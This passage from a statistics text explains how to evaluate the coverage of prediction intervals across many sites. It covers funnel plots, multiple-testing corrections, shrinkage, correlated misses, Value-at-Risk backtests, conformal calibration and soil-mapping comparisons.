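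Trends in coverage across groups can still be informative. In one of Pernot's examples, nominal 95% intervals covered 92% of 99 molecules, which is consistent with 95%. Pernot then ordered the molecules by stated uncertainty and calculated coverage in overlapping groups of about half the data. Coverage rose from 84% in the group with the smallest uncertainties to 100% in the group with the largest. This suggests that the narrow intervals were too narrow and the wide ones too wide.

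Once nearly every outcome is inside its interval, widening the intervals further also barely changes PICP. Pernot examined two models of chemical reaction rates whose 95% intervals both covered 99.5% of outcomes. The intervals were up to eight times too wide for one model and at most two times too wide for the other. Similarly, 100% coverage at station C does not show how much narrower the intervals could be.

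PICP has an advantage over some alternatives when a few errors are huge, because it counts each one as a single miss. Pernot (2024), in *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty*, compared it with the mean squared ratio of error to stated uncertainty, which one huge error can dominate. Of 33 data sets of material properties, 23 could be tested with PICP, and 18 of those passed. Only 17 could be tested with the squared ratio, which also required repeated resampling of the data. The two measures agreed on 13 of the 17 data sets that could be tested with both.

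Pernot allowed a tolerance of half a percentage point on either side of the 95% target in that study. Some tolerance is sensible with very large samples, because a test for exact equality will eventually reject any forecast as the sample grows. At a site with 100,000 observations, a PICP of 89.7% is 3.2 standard errors below 90%, the same z-value as at station A, but the shortfall is too small to matter to most users.

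### Funnel plots

A funnel plot shows many sites at once without hiding their differences in size. In *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, a study of how regulators compare hospitals, Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012) explain how to construct one. For coverage, the steps are:

1. Plot each site's PICP against its number of observations.
2. Draw a horizontal line at the nominal coverage.
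3. For each n, draw limits that would contain 95% of PICPs if true coverage equalled the nominal level. Outer limits at 99.8% are also common.
4. Examine the sites outside the limits.

The limits are wide on the left, where sites have few observations, and narrow towards the right. They depend only on n and the nominal coverage, so the evaluator can draw them before seeing any results.

A simple formula for the limits is 0.9 ± 1.96 × 0.3/√n, but for n = 10 it gives an upper limit of 109%. It is better to use quantiles of the binomial distribution, as *Measuring the diagnostic management and follow‐up imaging for glioma patients* does to compare Belgian hospitals. For 90% intervals, the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles are:

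| n | 95% funnel limits | Station |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% to 100% | D: 80%, inside |
| 20 | 75% to 100% | C: 100%, inside |
| 200 | 85.5% to 94% | B: 95%, above |
| 1,000 | 88.1% to 91.8% | A: 87%, below |

Seaton and Manktelow (2012), in *The probability of being identified as an outlier*, object to the common practice of drawing funnel limits from confidence intervals. A confidence interval uses an observed result to give plausible values for the unknown truth, whereas funnel limits are prediction intervals because they use an assumed truth to give plausible results. They calculated how often a hospital with exactly the expected death rate would fall above the upper 95% limit, which should happen 2.5% of the time. For hospitals with up to 50 expected deaths, the median probability was 3.0% with the textbook confidence interval, 1.2% with an "exact" confidence interval and 2.0% with prediction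 limits.

No method gives a correct forecaster exactly a 2.5% chance of falling beyond each limit, because the number of covered observations is always a whole number. At a site with ten observations, a correct forecaster falls below the lower coverage limit 1.3% of the time and can never exceed the upper one. Whole-number counts can matter at large sites too. Station A's coverage of 87.0% is just below the lower 99.8% limit from the simple formula, 87.07%, but the binomial limit is exactly 87.0%. No important decision should depend on which side of a limit such a site falls.

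Funnel plots do not show where the sites are. *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* pairs them with maps that display the same information, which is safer than colouring a map by raw PICP. Funnel plots also cannot show whether coverage is adequate at a site with few observations, because the limits there are wide and a site inside them may still have poor true coverage.

### Testing many sites at once

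If each of 500 correctly forecast sites had exactly a 5% chance of falling outside its 95% limits, about 25 would fall outside, so the number observed outside has to be compared with the number expected. Spiegelhalter and colleagues plotted changes in infection rates at 168 English hospital trusts. Sixteen were outside the 95% limits, compared with 8.4 expected by chance, so perhaps half of those flagged had nothing unusual about them. They make a similar estimate for an American rating system that gives one star or five stars to hospitals outside a central 90% region. If 10% to 15% of hospitals are at each end, where chance alone would put 5%, a third to a half of the one-star and five-star ratings are false alarms.

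The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%. With four stations, a two-sided p-value must be below 0.0125 to be significant. Doubling the probabilities in the first table gives p-values of 0.003 for A, 0.016 for B, 0.24 for C and 0.53 for D, so only A's is significant.

A milder remedy controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the flagged sites. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with k × 0.05/J, where J is the number of sites. It finds the largest k for which the p-value is at or below its threshold and flags the first k sites. The thresholds for four stations are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05. Only A and B meet theirs, so the procedure flags those two stations.

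Both corrections make it harder to detect real faults, especially at sites with few observations. With 500 sites, Bonferroni requires a p-value below 0.0001. At a site with ten observations, the intervals would have to miss at least seven to meet that threshold. Even if their true coverage were only 50%, this would happen just 17% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to groups within one data set. In the 2024 study, Pernot divided each of the 18 data sets that had passed into 20 groups by stated uncertainty. In the worst data set, four groups had the wrong coverage. If each group had a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one of the 18 data sets would have four or more about a quarter of the time. Pernot's tolerance makes false alarms rarer than that, but four failures in the worst of 18 data sets are still less striking than four in a data set tested alone.

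### Testing for variation beyond chance

An evaluator may first want to know whether true coverage varies between sites at all. One statistic adds up the squared deviations from pooled coverage P, each divided by its variance:

Q = Σ n_j (PICP_j − P)² / (P(1 − P))

If true coverage is the same at all J sites, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom, so it averages about J − 1. For the four stations, P is 88.5% and Q is 13.8, compared with an expected value of about 3. The p-value is 0.003, so true coverage probably varies between stations. Station B contributes 8.4 of the 13.8. The approximation is rough here because only about 2.3 misses are expected at C and 1.2 at D. A simulation from the binomial distribution would be more reliable.

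Testing against the pooled coverage P detects differences between sites but not an error they all share. If every site had a true coverage of 80% instead of the nominal 90%, Q would still be close to its expected value. Replacing P with 0.9 tests whether every site has the nominal coverage, and the test then has J degrees of freedom instead of J − 1.

With many sites, the evaluator can also estimate how much true coverage varies. Suppose 500 sites with 20 observations each have PICPs that average 90% with a standard deviation of 7.9 points. Chance alone would give a standard deviation of 6.7 points. Subtracting the variances gives 7.9² − 6.7² ≈ 17.5, so true coverage has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. Chance is very unlikely to produce a spread of 7.9 points across 500 sites, but with only 20 sites the same spread would have a p-value of about 0.12.

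Statisticians call such extra variation overdispersion. In hospital comparisons, they often widen the funnel limits to allow for it, because differences between patients that no model captures would otherwise make too many hospitals look abnormal. Pavlou and colleagues describe several ways to do this. *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study for the British research assessment REF, explains that the widened limits stop narrowing as n grows and run almost parallel.

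Widening the limits is harder to justify for coverage. A forecaster who labels intervals 90% at every site is claiming 90% coverage at each one, so if true coverage varies between sites, the claim is wrong at some of them. With a standard deviation of 4.2 points between sites, the widened 95% limits would extend from at least about 82% to 98%, however many observations a site has. A site with 83% coverage over 100,000 observations would pass as normal. Widened limits can identify sites that are unusual for the network, but the original limits are the right ones for checking the stated probability.

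### Shrinking small sites towards the average

Shrinkage replaces each PICP with a compromise between the site's own data and what is known about sites in general. It starts with a prior, a distribution for true coverage before seeing the site's results. A beta distribution is convenient. If the prior is Beta(a, b) and the site has X hits in n observations, the updated distribution is Beta(a + X, b + n − X), with mean

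(a + X)/(a + b + n)

The prior thus acts like a + b extra observations, of which a are hits. Beta(45, 5) has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 4.2 points, about the same as the variation between the 500 sites above.

For station D, with eight hits and two misses, the updated distribution is Beta(53, 7). Its mean is 53/60, or 88.3%, and 95% of its probability lies between 79% and 95%. D's ten observations have a weight of 10/60 and the prior 50/60, so the estimate moves only a sixth of the way from the prior mean of 90% to D's observed coverage of 80%.

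| Station | PICP | Estimate after shrinkage | Probability that true coverage is below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87% | 87.1% | 99.8% |
| B | 95% | 94.0% | 1% |
| C | 100% | 92.9% | 17% |
| D | 80% | 88.3% | 62% |

C and D no longer have the most extreme values. A and C are now equally far from 90%, but the last column shows that much more is known about A. The shrunken estimates therefore still need a measure of uncertainty.

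The result for a small site depends heavily on the prior. Beta(9, 1), which is equivalent to ten observations, gives 85.0% for D, while Beta(450, 50) gives 89.8%. For A, the same priors give 87.0% and 88.0%. Empirical Bayes methods make the choice of prior less arbitrary by estimating it from the sites, but four sites are far too few for a reliable estimate. The prior mean also need not be 90%. If most sites in the network have low coverage, shrinking towards the nominal level would hide this.

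Shrinkage reduces the average error over many sites but increases the error for sites that really are unusual. If D's true coverage were 60%, its estimate would still average 85% with the Beta(45, 5) prior. A user at that site would do better to use D's own PICP and its wide confidence interval.

In some problems, a method can borrow information from other sites without giving up reliability at each one. Bersson and Hoff (2024), in *Frequentist Prediction Sets for Species Abundance using Indirect Information*, worked with bird sightings from North Carolina counties, some of which had very few records. For each county they constructed a set of species that should contain the next bird seen with a stated probability. They used data from neighbouring counties to decide the order in which species enter the set, but only the county's own data to decide when to stop adding species. Good information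 from the neighbours makes the set smaller, and coverage cannot fall below the stated level even if that information is poor. The method improves the prediction sets but does not make a PICP from ten test observations any more precise.

### Why a minimum number of observations is a poor remedy

The simplest way to handle noisy sites is to drop those below some minimum n. This is reasonable when a method fails in small samples, and Pavlou and colleagues mention excluding small hospitals from a model whose normal approximation breaks down. But a binomial calculation works for any n, and many small sites together can be informative. A cutoff of 30 would discard 300 sites with ten observations each, although their pooled coverage would rest on 3,000 observations and have a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points.

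A cutoff can also bias the results, because sites with few observations often differ from the rest. They may be new, remote or exposed to weather that damages instruments, and forecasts may be worse there for the same reasons. Suppose true coverage is 91% at 200 sites with long records and 84% at 300 sites with short ones. Average coverage over all 500 sites is 86.8%, but an evaluator who kept only the sites with long records would report about 91% and conclude that the intervals were slightly too wide.

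Setting a minimum number of observations does not make the remaining sites comparable. If they have between 30 and 10,000 observations, the standard error of their coverage still ranges from 5.5 percentage points to 0.3, and the sites with the fewest observations will again fill both ends of a ranking. If a minimum is unavoidable, for example to keep a map readable, the evaluator can report how many sites were removed and give their pooled coverage separately.

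## Correlated observations and unequal training data

Forecast misses often come in runs. If a storm pushes one observation outside its interval, the next is more likely to fall outside too. The n observations at a site then amount to fewer than n independent tests, and the binomial standard error is too small.

### Effective sample size

Let ρ_k be the correlation between two results (1 for a hit, 0 for a miss) that are k observations apart. When n is large, the variance of PICP is approximately

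(p(1 − p)/n) × (1 + 2 Σ ρ_k)

If the correlation between neighbours is ρ and decays geometrically, so that ρ_k = ρᵏ, the factor on the right becomes (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give the same variance:

effective n ≈ n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

Station A, the weather station with 1,000 observations and 87% coverage, had a z-value of −3.2 under independence. Correlation weakens that evidence:

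| Correlation between neighbouring results | Effective n | z for station A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | −3.2 |
| 0.25 | 600 | −2.4 |
| 0.5 | 333 | −1.8 |
| 0.8 | 111 | −1.1 |

For intervals with 90% coverage, a correlation of 0.5 means that the chance of a miss is 55% after a miss and 5% after a hit. With an effective sample size of 333, the Wilson interval for A's true coverage widens from 85%–89% to 83%–90%, which includes the nominal level.

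The evaluator should estimate ρ from the hits and misses rather than from the forecast errors, which are usually more strongly correlated. For example, if the errors are normal with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, and all the intervals have the same width, the correlation between neighbouring hits is only about 0.16. A thousand such observations are equivalent to about 700 independent ones.

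Even the best possible forecasts for several steps ahead have correlated errors. For example, ten-day forecasts issued today and tomorrow will both miss a shock that arrives next week. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, cite a result by Wang and Hyndman that the errors of the best possible h-step forecasts are approximately a moving average of order h − 1. Under this approximation, only errors less than h steps apart can be correlated. Testing only every h-th forecast would remove most of the correlation but discard most of the data.

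### Sites that share the same events

One weather system or epidemic wave can cause misses at many sites at once. If hits at any two of J sites on the same date have correlation r, the variance of that date's average coverage is larger than under independence by the design effect

1 + (J − 1)r

With 500 sites and r = 0.1, the design effect is 50.9. Thirty independent dates then provide 15,000 observations, but these count as only about 295 independent ones. The standard error of pooled coverage is therefore 1.7 percentage points instead of 0.2. Adding dates reduces this error, but adding sites barely does, because one date can never count as more than 1/r independent observations, or 10 in this example.

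Correlation between sites doesn't change each site's standard error, but it makes the number of sites outside the funnel limits less predictable. On average, about 25 of 500 correctly forecast sites would fall outside the limits, but one bad week could push many more below the lower limit at once.

Value-at-Risk is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days, such as 1%, so it is the bound of a one-sided prediction interval. Christoffersen and Pelletier (2003), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, describe six large American banks that had fewer misses than expected in total, but whose misses were large and appeared to cluster in time and across banks. A regulator concerned with the whole banking system would care about that clustering even though each bank looked cautious judged by its total number of misses.

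### Resampling blocks and clusters

Formulas for effective n need an assumption about how correlation decays. The block bootstrap avoids it:

1. Cut the record into blocks of consecutive observations.
2. Draw blocks at random with replacement until the new record is as long as the original.
3. Compute PICP for the new record.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the standard deviation of the results as the standard error.

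Blocks must be long enough to contain most of the correlation. With ρ = 0.5, the correct variance is 3 times the variance for independent observations. Blocks of 10 give a factor of 2.6 on average, and blocks of 50 give 2.9. But 1,000 observations contain only 20 separate blocks of 50, so the standard error estimated from long blocks is imprecise.

For a network of sites, each block should include every site on the chosen dates to preserve the correlation between sites. Resampling these blocks shows how much coverage might change in another period at the same sites. To estimate how much it might change at other sites, the evaluator can group sites into regions that rarely share weather and resample whole regions. Neither method can account for events missing from the record. For example, if all the data come from one epidemic wave, resampling its days cannot show how coverage would differ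 in the next wave.

### Kupiec's test of total coverage

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a test of whether the overall miss rate equals α. It compares how probable the observed misses are under the observed miss rate and under the nominal one. With x misses in n observations and α̂ = x/n, the statistic is

LR_uc = 2 [x ln(α̂/α) + (n − x) ln((1 − α̂)/(1 − α))]

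It is zero if α̂ = α and grows as the two rates diverge. In large samples of independent observations, correct intervals exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. Station A has 130 misses in 1,000, so

LR_uc = 2 [130 ln(0.13/0.10) + 870 ln(0.87/0.90)] ≈ 9.2

| Station | Misses | Observations | Kupiec's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 130 | 1,000 | 9.2 |
| B | 10 | 200 | 6.7 |
| C | 0 | 20 | 4.2 |
| D | 2 | 10 | 0.9 |

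The 3.84 threshold is unreliable for small samples. Station C's statistic of 4.2 exceeds it, although correct intervals would cover all 20 observations 12% of the time. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, regards the statistic as undefined when there are no misses, because it then contains the logarithm of zero. The value of 4.2 uses the common convention that 0 × ln 0 equals 0. Campbell suggests the z-value as an alternative, and Station C's is only 1.5.

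Dependence makes the test reject too often. When ρ = 0.5 and the intervals have correct total coverage, the statistic is on average about three times as large as under independence, and it exceeds the 3.84 threshold about 26% of the time. Dividing A's statistic by 3 gives 3.1, which is below the threshold.

The test can also fail to detect serious faults when few observations fall outside the interval. Campbell reports Kupiec's calculation for a bank whose 1% Value-at-Risk is actually exceeded 3% of the time. The test has a 65% chance of detecting the error with one year of daily data, and roughly a 90% chance with two.

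### Christoffersen's tests of independence and conditional coverage

Kupiec's test ignores the order of the misses. So did the banking rules that Campbell describes, under which four misses in 250 days left a bank's capital requirement unchanged, even if they fell on four consecutive days. Christoffersen tests the order by asking whether a miss is more likely after a miss than after a hit. Suppose station A's 999 pairs of neighbouring observations divide as follows:

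| | Next is a hit | Next is a miss | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a hit | 812 | 57 | 6.6% |
| After a miss | 57 | 73 | 56.2% |

Write π₀₁ for the probability of a miss after a hit, π₁₁ for the probability of a miss after a miss, and T for the number of pairs of each kind. The log-likelihood of the sequence is

T₀₀ ln(1 − π₀₁) + T₀₁ ln π₀₁ + T₁₀ ln(1 − π₁₁) + T₁₁ ln π₁₁

The independence statistic, LR_ind, is twice the drop in log-likelihood when a single miss rate replaces the two separate ones. For this table it is about 174, well above the same threshold of 3.84. The difference between the two miss rates, 56.2% − 6.6% ≈ 0.5, also estimates the correlation ρ.

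The test of conditional coverage checks whether both probabilities equal α. Lopez (1998) explains in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates* that the test statistic is LR_uc + LR_ind, with a threshold of 5.99. Station A's statistic is about 183. Dependence causes false rejections in Kupiec's test but not in this one, because this test also checks independence.

Coverage is 93% after a hit and 44% after a miss, so a forecaster who knew the last interval had missed should have widened the next one. This fault is separate from wrong total coverage, which these misses would not firmly establish. For forecasts several steps ahead, the same pattern might not be a fault, because the forecaster issues the next interval before learning whether the last one missed.

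Christoffersen and Pelletier point out that comparing neighbouring observations can overlook other kinds of clustering. They use the gaps between misses instead. If each observation has an independent chance α of a miss, the chance that the next miss comes exactly d observations later is (1 − α)^(d−1) α, and the average gap is 1/α, or 10 for 90% intervals. Clustering produces too many short gaps and too many long ones. Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour (2011, *Testing interval forecasts*) split the record into blocks of equal length and test whether the number of misses per block follows a binomial distribution.

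Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, found Christoffersen's approach inappropriate when variability follows a repeating pattern, and used a regression-based test on intraday share-index futures prices. For instance, if hourly intervals tend to miss at 3 p.m., the misses occur 24 hours apart, and comparing neighbouring hours might not detect the pattern.

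None of these tests works well with few misses. In one of Lopez's simulations, a bank estimated its 1% Value-at-Risk from its past 500 returns and ignored changes in volatility. Over 250 days, Kupiec's test rejected this method 23% of the time and the conditional coverage test rejected it 33% of the time. A site like D, with two misses, provides almost no data for these tests.

### Coverage over short periods

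Computing PICP over a rolling window shows when coverage failed. Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, compute it over every run of 100 consecutive forecasts and take the root-mean-square deviation of these values from the nominal level. They tested 80% intervals from three large forecasting models on daily bicycle rentals in Washington. Overall coverage was close to 80%, but rolling coverage dropped below 60% in some periods.

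Their results for the Colorado River's flow show how much a total can hide. Both methods below adjusted the same model's forecasts for one to four steps ahead.

| Method | Total coverage | Rolling-window error | Median width (cubic feet per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference | 80.4% | 19.2 points | 1,226 |
| Volatility correction | 80.3% | 6.2 points | 938 |

Adaptive conformal inference changes the nominal level gradually after each hit or miss. The volatility correction also uses the size of recent errors, so it can widen intervals quickly after a large error. Even with correct 80% intervals and independent hits, chance alone gives a rolling-window error of about 4 points for windows of 100, so zero is not a realistic target and 6.2 points is close to the best possible.

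El Halabi and Brandt instead report coverage in the worst window, using lengths of 100 and 250. This suits a user who could not survive one bad period, but the result depends on the length of the record. If correct 90% intervals have independent hits, the worst of 10 separate windows of 100 will typically be 5 or 6 percentage points from the nominal level, and the worst of 70 will be about 8 points away. Overlapping windows make the worst one more extreme. Long records therefore look worse on this measure, whereas PICP varies most at sites with short records. Comparing sites over the same number of windows removes the effect of record length.

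### Few test cases or few calibration cases

A small training or calibration set changes coverage itself. Adding test data makes the measurement of coverage more precise but does not correct that change.

The exact size of this effect is known for split conformal prediction. With n withheld cases, the margin of a 90% interval is the k-th smallest error, where k is 0.9(n + 1) rounded up. True coverage is the probability that a new error is no larger than this margin. If errors are independent and continuous, replacing each with its cumulative probability gives n random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. True coverage is the k-th smallest of these numbers, which follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution.

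With 20 calibration cases, k is 19 and the distribution is Beta(19, 2). Its mean is 90.5% and its standard deviation is 6.3 points, so about one site in six would have true coverage below 85%. With 1,000 calibration cases, the standard deviation is 0.9 points. The conformal guarantee holds in both cases because it applies to average coverage over possible calibration sets.

| Calibration cases per site | Test cases per site | Spread of true coverage (points) | Measurement error (points) | Spread of PICPs (points) |
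|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 6.3 | 0.9 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.9 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 9.0 |

A map of site PICPs would look much the same with 20 calibration cases and 1,000 test cases per site as with 1,000 calibration cases and 20 test cases. The variation between sites is mostly real when the calibration set is small, so users at sites with low PICPs should expect low coverage to continue, but it is mostly noise when the test set is small. An evaluator should therefore report the number of calibration cases and the number of test cases for every site. New sites often have few of either.

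Other methods can lose coverage on average when training data are scarce. If a forecaster estimates the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution from ten observations and treats the estimates as exact, the 90% intervals cover only about 85% of new observations on average. The Student's t prediction interval described earlier corrects this.

Correlation reduces the effective size of calibration sets as well as test sets. In one of El Halabi and Brandt's simulations, the correlation between errors decayed geometrically and the calibration window held 500 past errors. When neighbouring errors had a correlation of 0.95 and feedback arrived late, interval scores were worse than with independent errors. El Halabi and Brandt suggest that the window may have held too few effectively independent errors. For estimating a mean, 500 errors with that correlation provide about as much information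 as 13 independent ones.

### Borrowing data from other sites

A site with only 20 calibration cases could use the errors from the whole network instead of its own. This nearly removes the random variation in coverage but introduces a bias if the site is unusual. If errors are normal and the site's are 20% larger than typical, intervals with the typical width cover 83% of its outcomes instead of 90%. That 7-point shortfall is about as large as the random variation from using the site's own 20 cases. If the site's errors are only 10% larger, coverage is 86.5%, and using the network's errors is probably better.

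Statisticians often compromise by shrinking each site's estimate towards the network's. Bersson and Hoff (2022), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction for Small Areas*, show that the resulting intervals have correct coverage on average across sites if the model is right, but that coverage falls towards zero as a site's mean moves away from the network's. They illustrate this with three observations per site, a variance of 1 within sites and a variance of ½ between them. For 90% intervals, those values give:

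| Distance of the site's mean from the network's (standard deviations between sites) | True coverage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91% |
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 87% |
| 3 | 81% |
| 5 | 64% |

In return, the intervals are 5% narrower than those based only on the site's own three observations. Pooled coverage would not show the problem at outlying sites, and each of those sites may have too few observations to detect it separately.

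Bersson and Hoff's conformal method keeps the coverage guarantee at each site. For each possible value of the next observation, it adds the value to the site's own n observations and ranks all n + 1 values by their plausibility under a model informed by other sites. The interval excludes the possible value if it ranks among the least plausible share α. The actual next observation is equally likely to have any rank, so coverage holds even if the model is wrong, but a bad model makes the interval wider. In simulations with three observations and a borrowed mean that was exactly right, 75% intervals were 17.6% narrower than those from a conformal method that didn't borrow from other sites.

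One study tested a method that borrows information across groups on 919 household radon readings from 85 Minnesota counties, 46% of which had five readings or fewer. Using data from other counties and measurements of uranium in the soil made the intervals narrower in 68.3% of the counties compared. However, the nominal coverage was only between 67% and 80%, depending on the number of readings, because a county's own sample size limits the coverage this kind of method can guarantee, even with data from other counties.

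The same limit appeared in their study of birds in North Carolina, where the number of birds recorded per county ranged from 8 to about 50,000. Borrowing made the 95% prediction sets smaller in 65 of 99 counties and left 20 the same size. For a county with 24 birds, the set shrank from all 393 species to 80, but the sets for the two counties with 8 and 14 birds still contained every species.

Bersson and Hoff require the borrowed data to be independent of the site's own data. That was reasonable for separately collected bird records, but neighbouring gauges that measure the same flood would not meet this requirement.

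### Records from different periods

Two sites can have different coverage because their records contain different mixes of conditions. Suppose the intervals at sites E and F both cover 94% of outcomes on ordinary days and 80% on stormy days. E's record has 800 ordinary days and 200 stormy ones. F opened later, and its record has 100 of each. Overall coverage is then 91.2% at E and 87% at F.

| | Site E | Site F |
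|---|---|---|
| Expected PICP over the full record | 91.2% | 87.0% |
| Expected PICP over the 200 days they share | 87.0% | 87.0% |

The 4.2-point gap comes entirely from the dates, and restricting the comparison to shared dates removes it.

Comparing sites on the same dates also reduces noise, because an event that affects both sites cancels out of the difference between their PICPs. Over 200 common days with 90% coverage at both sites, this difference has a standard error of 3.0 points if the sites are independent, but only 2.1 points if their hits have a correlation of 0.5. Only days when one site had a hit and the other a miss provide information about the difference. If E alone missed on 4 days and F alone missed on 12, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 8% of the time, assuming equal true coverage and independent days.

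Comparing sites only on common dates discards data. It would leave at most ten observations each from stations A and D, and a large network may have no date on which every site reported. In that case, the evaluator can compare sites in pairs, or calculate coverage separately for ordinary and stormy days and weight the results to give both sites the same mix. Weighting F's results to match E's mix of 80% ordinary days raises F's expected coverage to 91.2%. The groups should depend on what the forecaster knew in advance, such as a storm warning, because grouping by the outcome distorts coverage.

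### Data missing because of the outcome

Reweighting cannot correct for missing data if the outcome determines what is missing. For example, a river gauge may fail in floods. With correct 90% intervals, the river level is above the upper bound on 5 days in 100 and below the lower bound on another 5. If the gauge fails on 4 of the 5 days above the upper bound, the record contains 96 days, 90 of them inside the intervals, and PICP is 93.8%. The intervals then appear too wide although they are correct. Having five misses below and only one above is a sign of the missing data, but a biased forecast would also produce an imbalance.

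The fault is harder to see if the forecaster calibrated the intervals with the same gauge. Calibration then aims to cover 90% of recorded days. If the intervals miss on all the unrecorded days, true coverage is 0.90 × 96% = 86.4%. The test data have the same gap, so PICP will be close to 90% however long the record is. Comparing two such gauges on days when both worked is fair to both sites, but it does not measure coverage in floods.

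Knowing why the gauge failed can recover some of the missing results. If it fails only when the water is above 4 metres, a failure on a day with an interval from 2.1 to 3.6 metres must be a miss. If the interval is from 2.5 to 4.8 metres, the result is unknown unless a high-water mark or another gauge gives the level. If some days remain unknown, the PICP can only be given as a range, as with the iced-up wind mast.

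## Results from forecasts tested at many locations

On real data, coverage, width and scores often rank the same forecasts differently. The most detailed example is the soil study by Schmidinger and Heuvelink, who evaluated five models with all three measures at many nominal levels. They predicted the pH and organic carbon of the top 20 cm of soil in Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and tested each model on the 25 random splits of 2,016 sites described earlier. The figures below come from the study's preprint.

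### Five models of soil pH

- The null model ignores location and issues the distribution of the training samples everywhere.
- Quantile regression forest combines many decision trees and derives its quantiles from the training samples that the trees group with the new site.
- The post-processed forest predicts a single value with a random forest, then fits quantiles to the relation between predicted and observed values.
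- Kriging with external drift adds interpolated residuals to a linear regression and assumes a normal distribution.
- The quantile regression neural network estimates the quantiles directly.

The central predictions of all models except the null model were almost equally accurate, with root-mean-square errors between 0.81 and 0.83 pH units. The null model's error was 1.26. The uncertainty estimates differed more. In the table, the reliability part of the CRPS measures how far the average coverage of the quantiles was from nominal. Lower values are better in every numerical column.

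| Model | Coverage of central intervals | Mean CRPS | Median CRPS | Reliability part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null model | Close to nominal | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.0016 |
| Quantile regression forest | Up to about 5 points too high at middle levels | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.0071 |
| Post-processed forest | Close to nominal | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.0012 |
| Kriging | Close to nominal | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.0010 |
| Neural network | Close to nominal up to the 60% interval, about 20 points too low at 99% | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.0117 |

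Ranking by coverage would put the null model ahead of quantile regression forest, although the null model had by far the worst CRPS. Kriging had slightly narrower intervals than quantile regression forest between the 10% and 90% levels, and its coverage was closer to nominal. Yet the forest had the best interval score of the five models throughout that range. Schmidinger and Heuvelink attribute this to kriging's larger misses. Kriging had a slightly better median CRPS, which a few large errors barely affect. The forest's excess coverage added little to its CRPS, since the reliability part made up less than 2% of the total.

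The neural network's 99% intervals were about 46% narrower than the next narrowest, those of the post-processed forest, but they covered only about 79% of outcomes. Its 80% intervals also covered too few outcomes, about 70%, because about 15% fell in each of the lowest and highest tenths of its predictive distributions. Schmidinger and Heuvelink suggest that the cause of the low coverage may be their choice of settings for the network, which they tuned for accurate central predictions rather than accurate quantiles.

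At the 99% level, both the neural network and kriging had worse interval scores than the null model, even though kriging's intervals were narrower than the null model's and covered close to 99% of outcomes. Kriging scored poorly because the penalty for a miss at this level is 200 times the distance between the outcome and the interval. If 1% of outcomes miss by an average of 1 pH unit, they add 200 × 0.01 × 1 = 2 pH units to the average score. The few outcomes that kriging missed were far outside its intervals, perhaps because a normal distribution gives very little probability to extreme values.

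However, this result depends on very few sites. Correct 99% intervals would miss about five of the 504 test sites in each split, and about 20 sites in the whole data set. The ranking at lower levels is based on much more data.

### A one-sided bias in soil carbon

For organic carbon, which Schmidinger and Heuvelink analysed on a logarithmic scale, kriging's central 10% interval covered about 11% of outcomes. The total was close to 10%, but quantile coverage shows a bias. About 49% of outcomes fell below the interval's lower limit (the 45% quantile) and about 40% fell above its upper limit (the 55% quantile), when 45% should have fallen on each side.

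Too many outcomes fell between kriging's 10% and 60% quantiles, too few between its 60% and 90% quantiles, and slightly too many above its 90% quantile. A normal forecast distribution would produce this pattern if the actual errors were skewed, with many outcomes a little below the forecast mean and a few far above it. The bias was therefore not a uniform shift, and simply lowering kriging's forecasts would not have corrected it.

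The neural network had a smaller bias of the same kind. Neither model had a meaningful one-sided bias for pH, so a model that passes the quantile check for one soil property still needs checking for another.

### Good coverage from wide intervals

In *Comparing uncertainty quantification methods for Random Forest-based digital soil mapping*, Hints, Aunap and colleagues (2026) tested five ways to construct 90% intervals for soil organic carbon in Estonia. They divided 1,004 observations into five parts and predicted each part with models fitted to the other four. Widths in the table are in percentage points of carbon content.

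| Method | Coverage, all sites | Coverage, 35 wetland sites | Mean width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression forest | 92% | 97% | 19.7 |
| Forest with one conformal correction | 90% | 100% | 20.4 |
| Forest with a conformal correction for each land use | 92% | 89% | 20.6 |
| Margin that varies with the environment | 94% | 94% | 21.3 |
| One margin for each land use | 91% | 91% | 27.8 |

The last method was the most consistent of the five, with between 90% and 93% coverage on arable land, forest, grassland and wetland. It also had the worst interval score, and its intervals were on average 41% wider than those of the uncorrected forest model. It puts the same margin around every prediction within a land-use class, however easy or difficult the site is to predict.

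Its intervals also have the wrong shape. On arable land they averaged 32 percentage points wide, although predictions there were typically only a few per cent carbon. An interval that extends 16 points on both sides of such a prediction includes many impossible negative values. The uncorrected forest's intervals allow for the skew in carbon values, and on arable land, forest and grassland their upper part was about three times as wide as their lower part.

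The single conformal correction brought overall coverage closest to 90%, but the uncorrected forest covered more outcomes with a smaller mean width. Their interval scores were almost the same, so bringing coverage closer to 90% gave no clear improvement. On arable land, the corrected intervals were wider than the uncorrected ones by mean width (14.0 compared with 13.3) but much narrower by median width (7.0 compared with 11.2).

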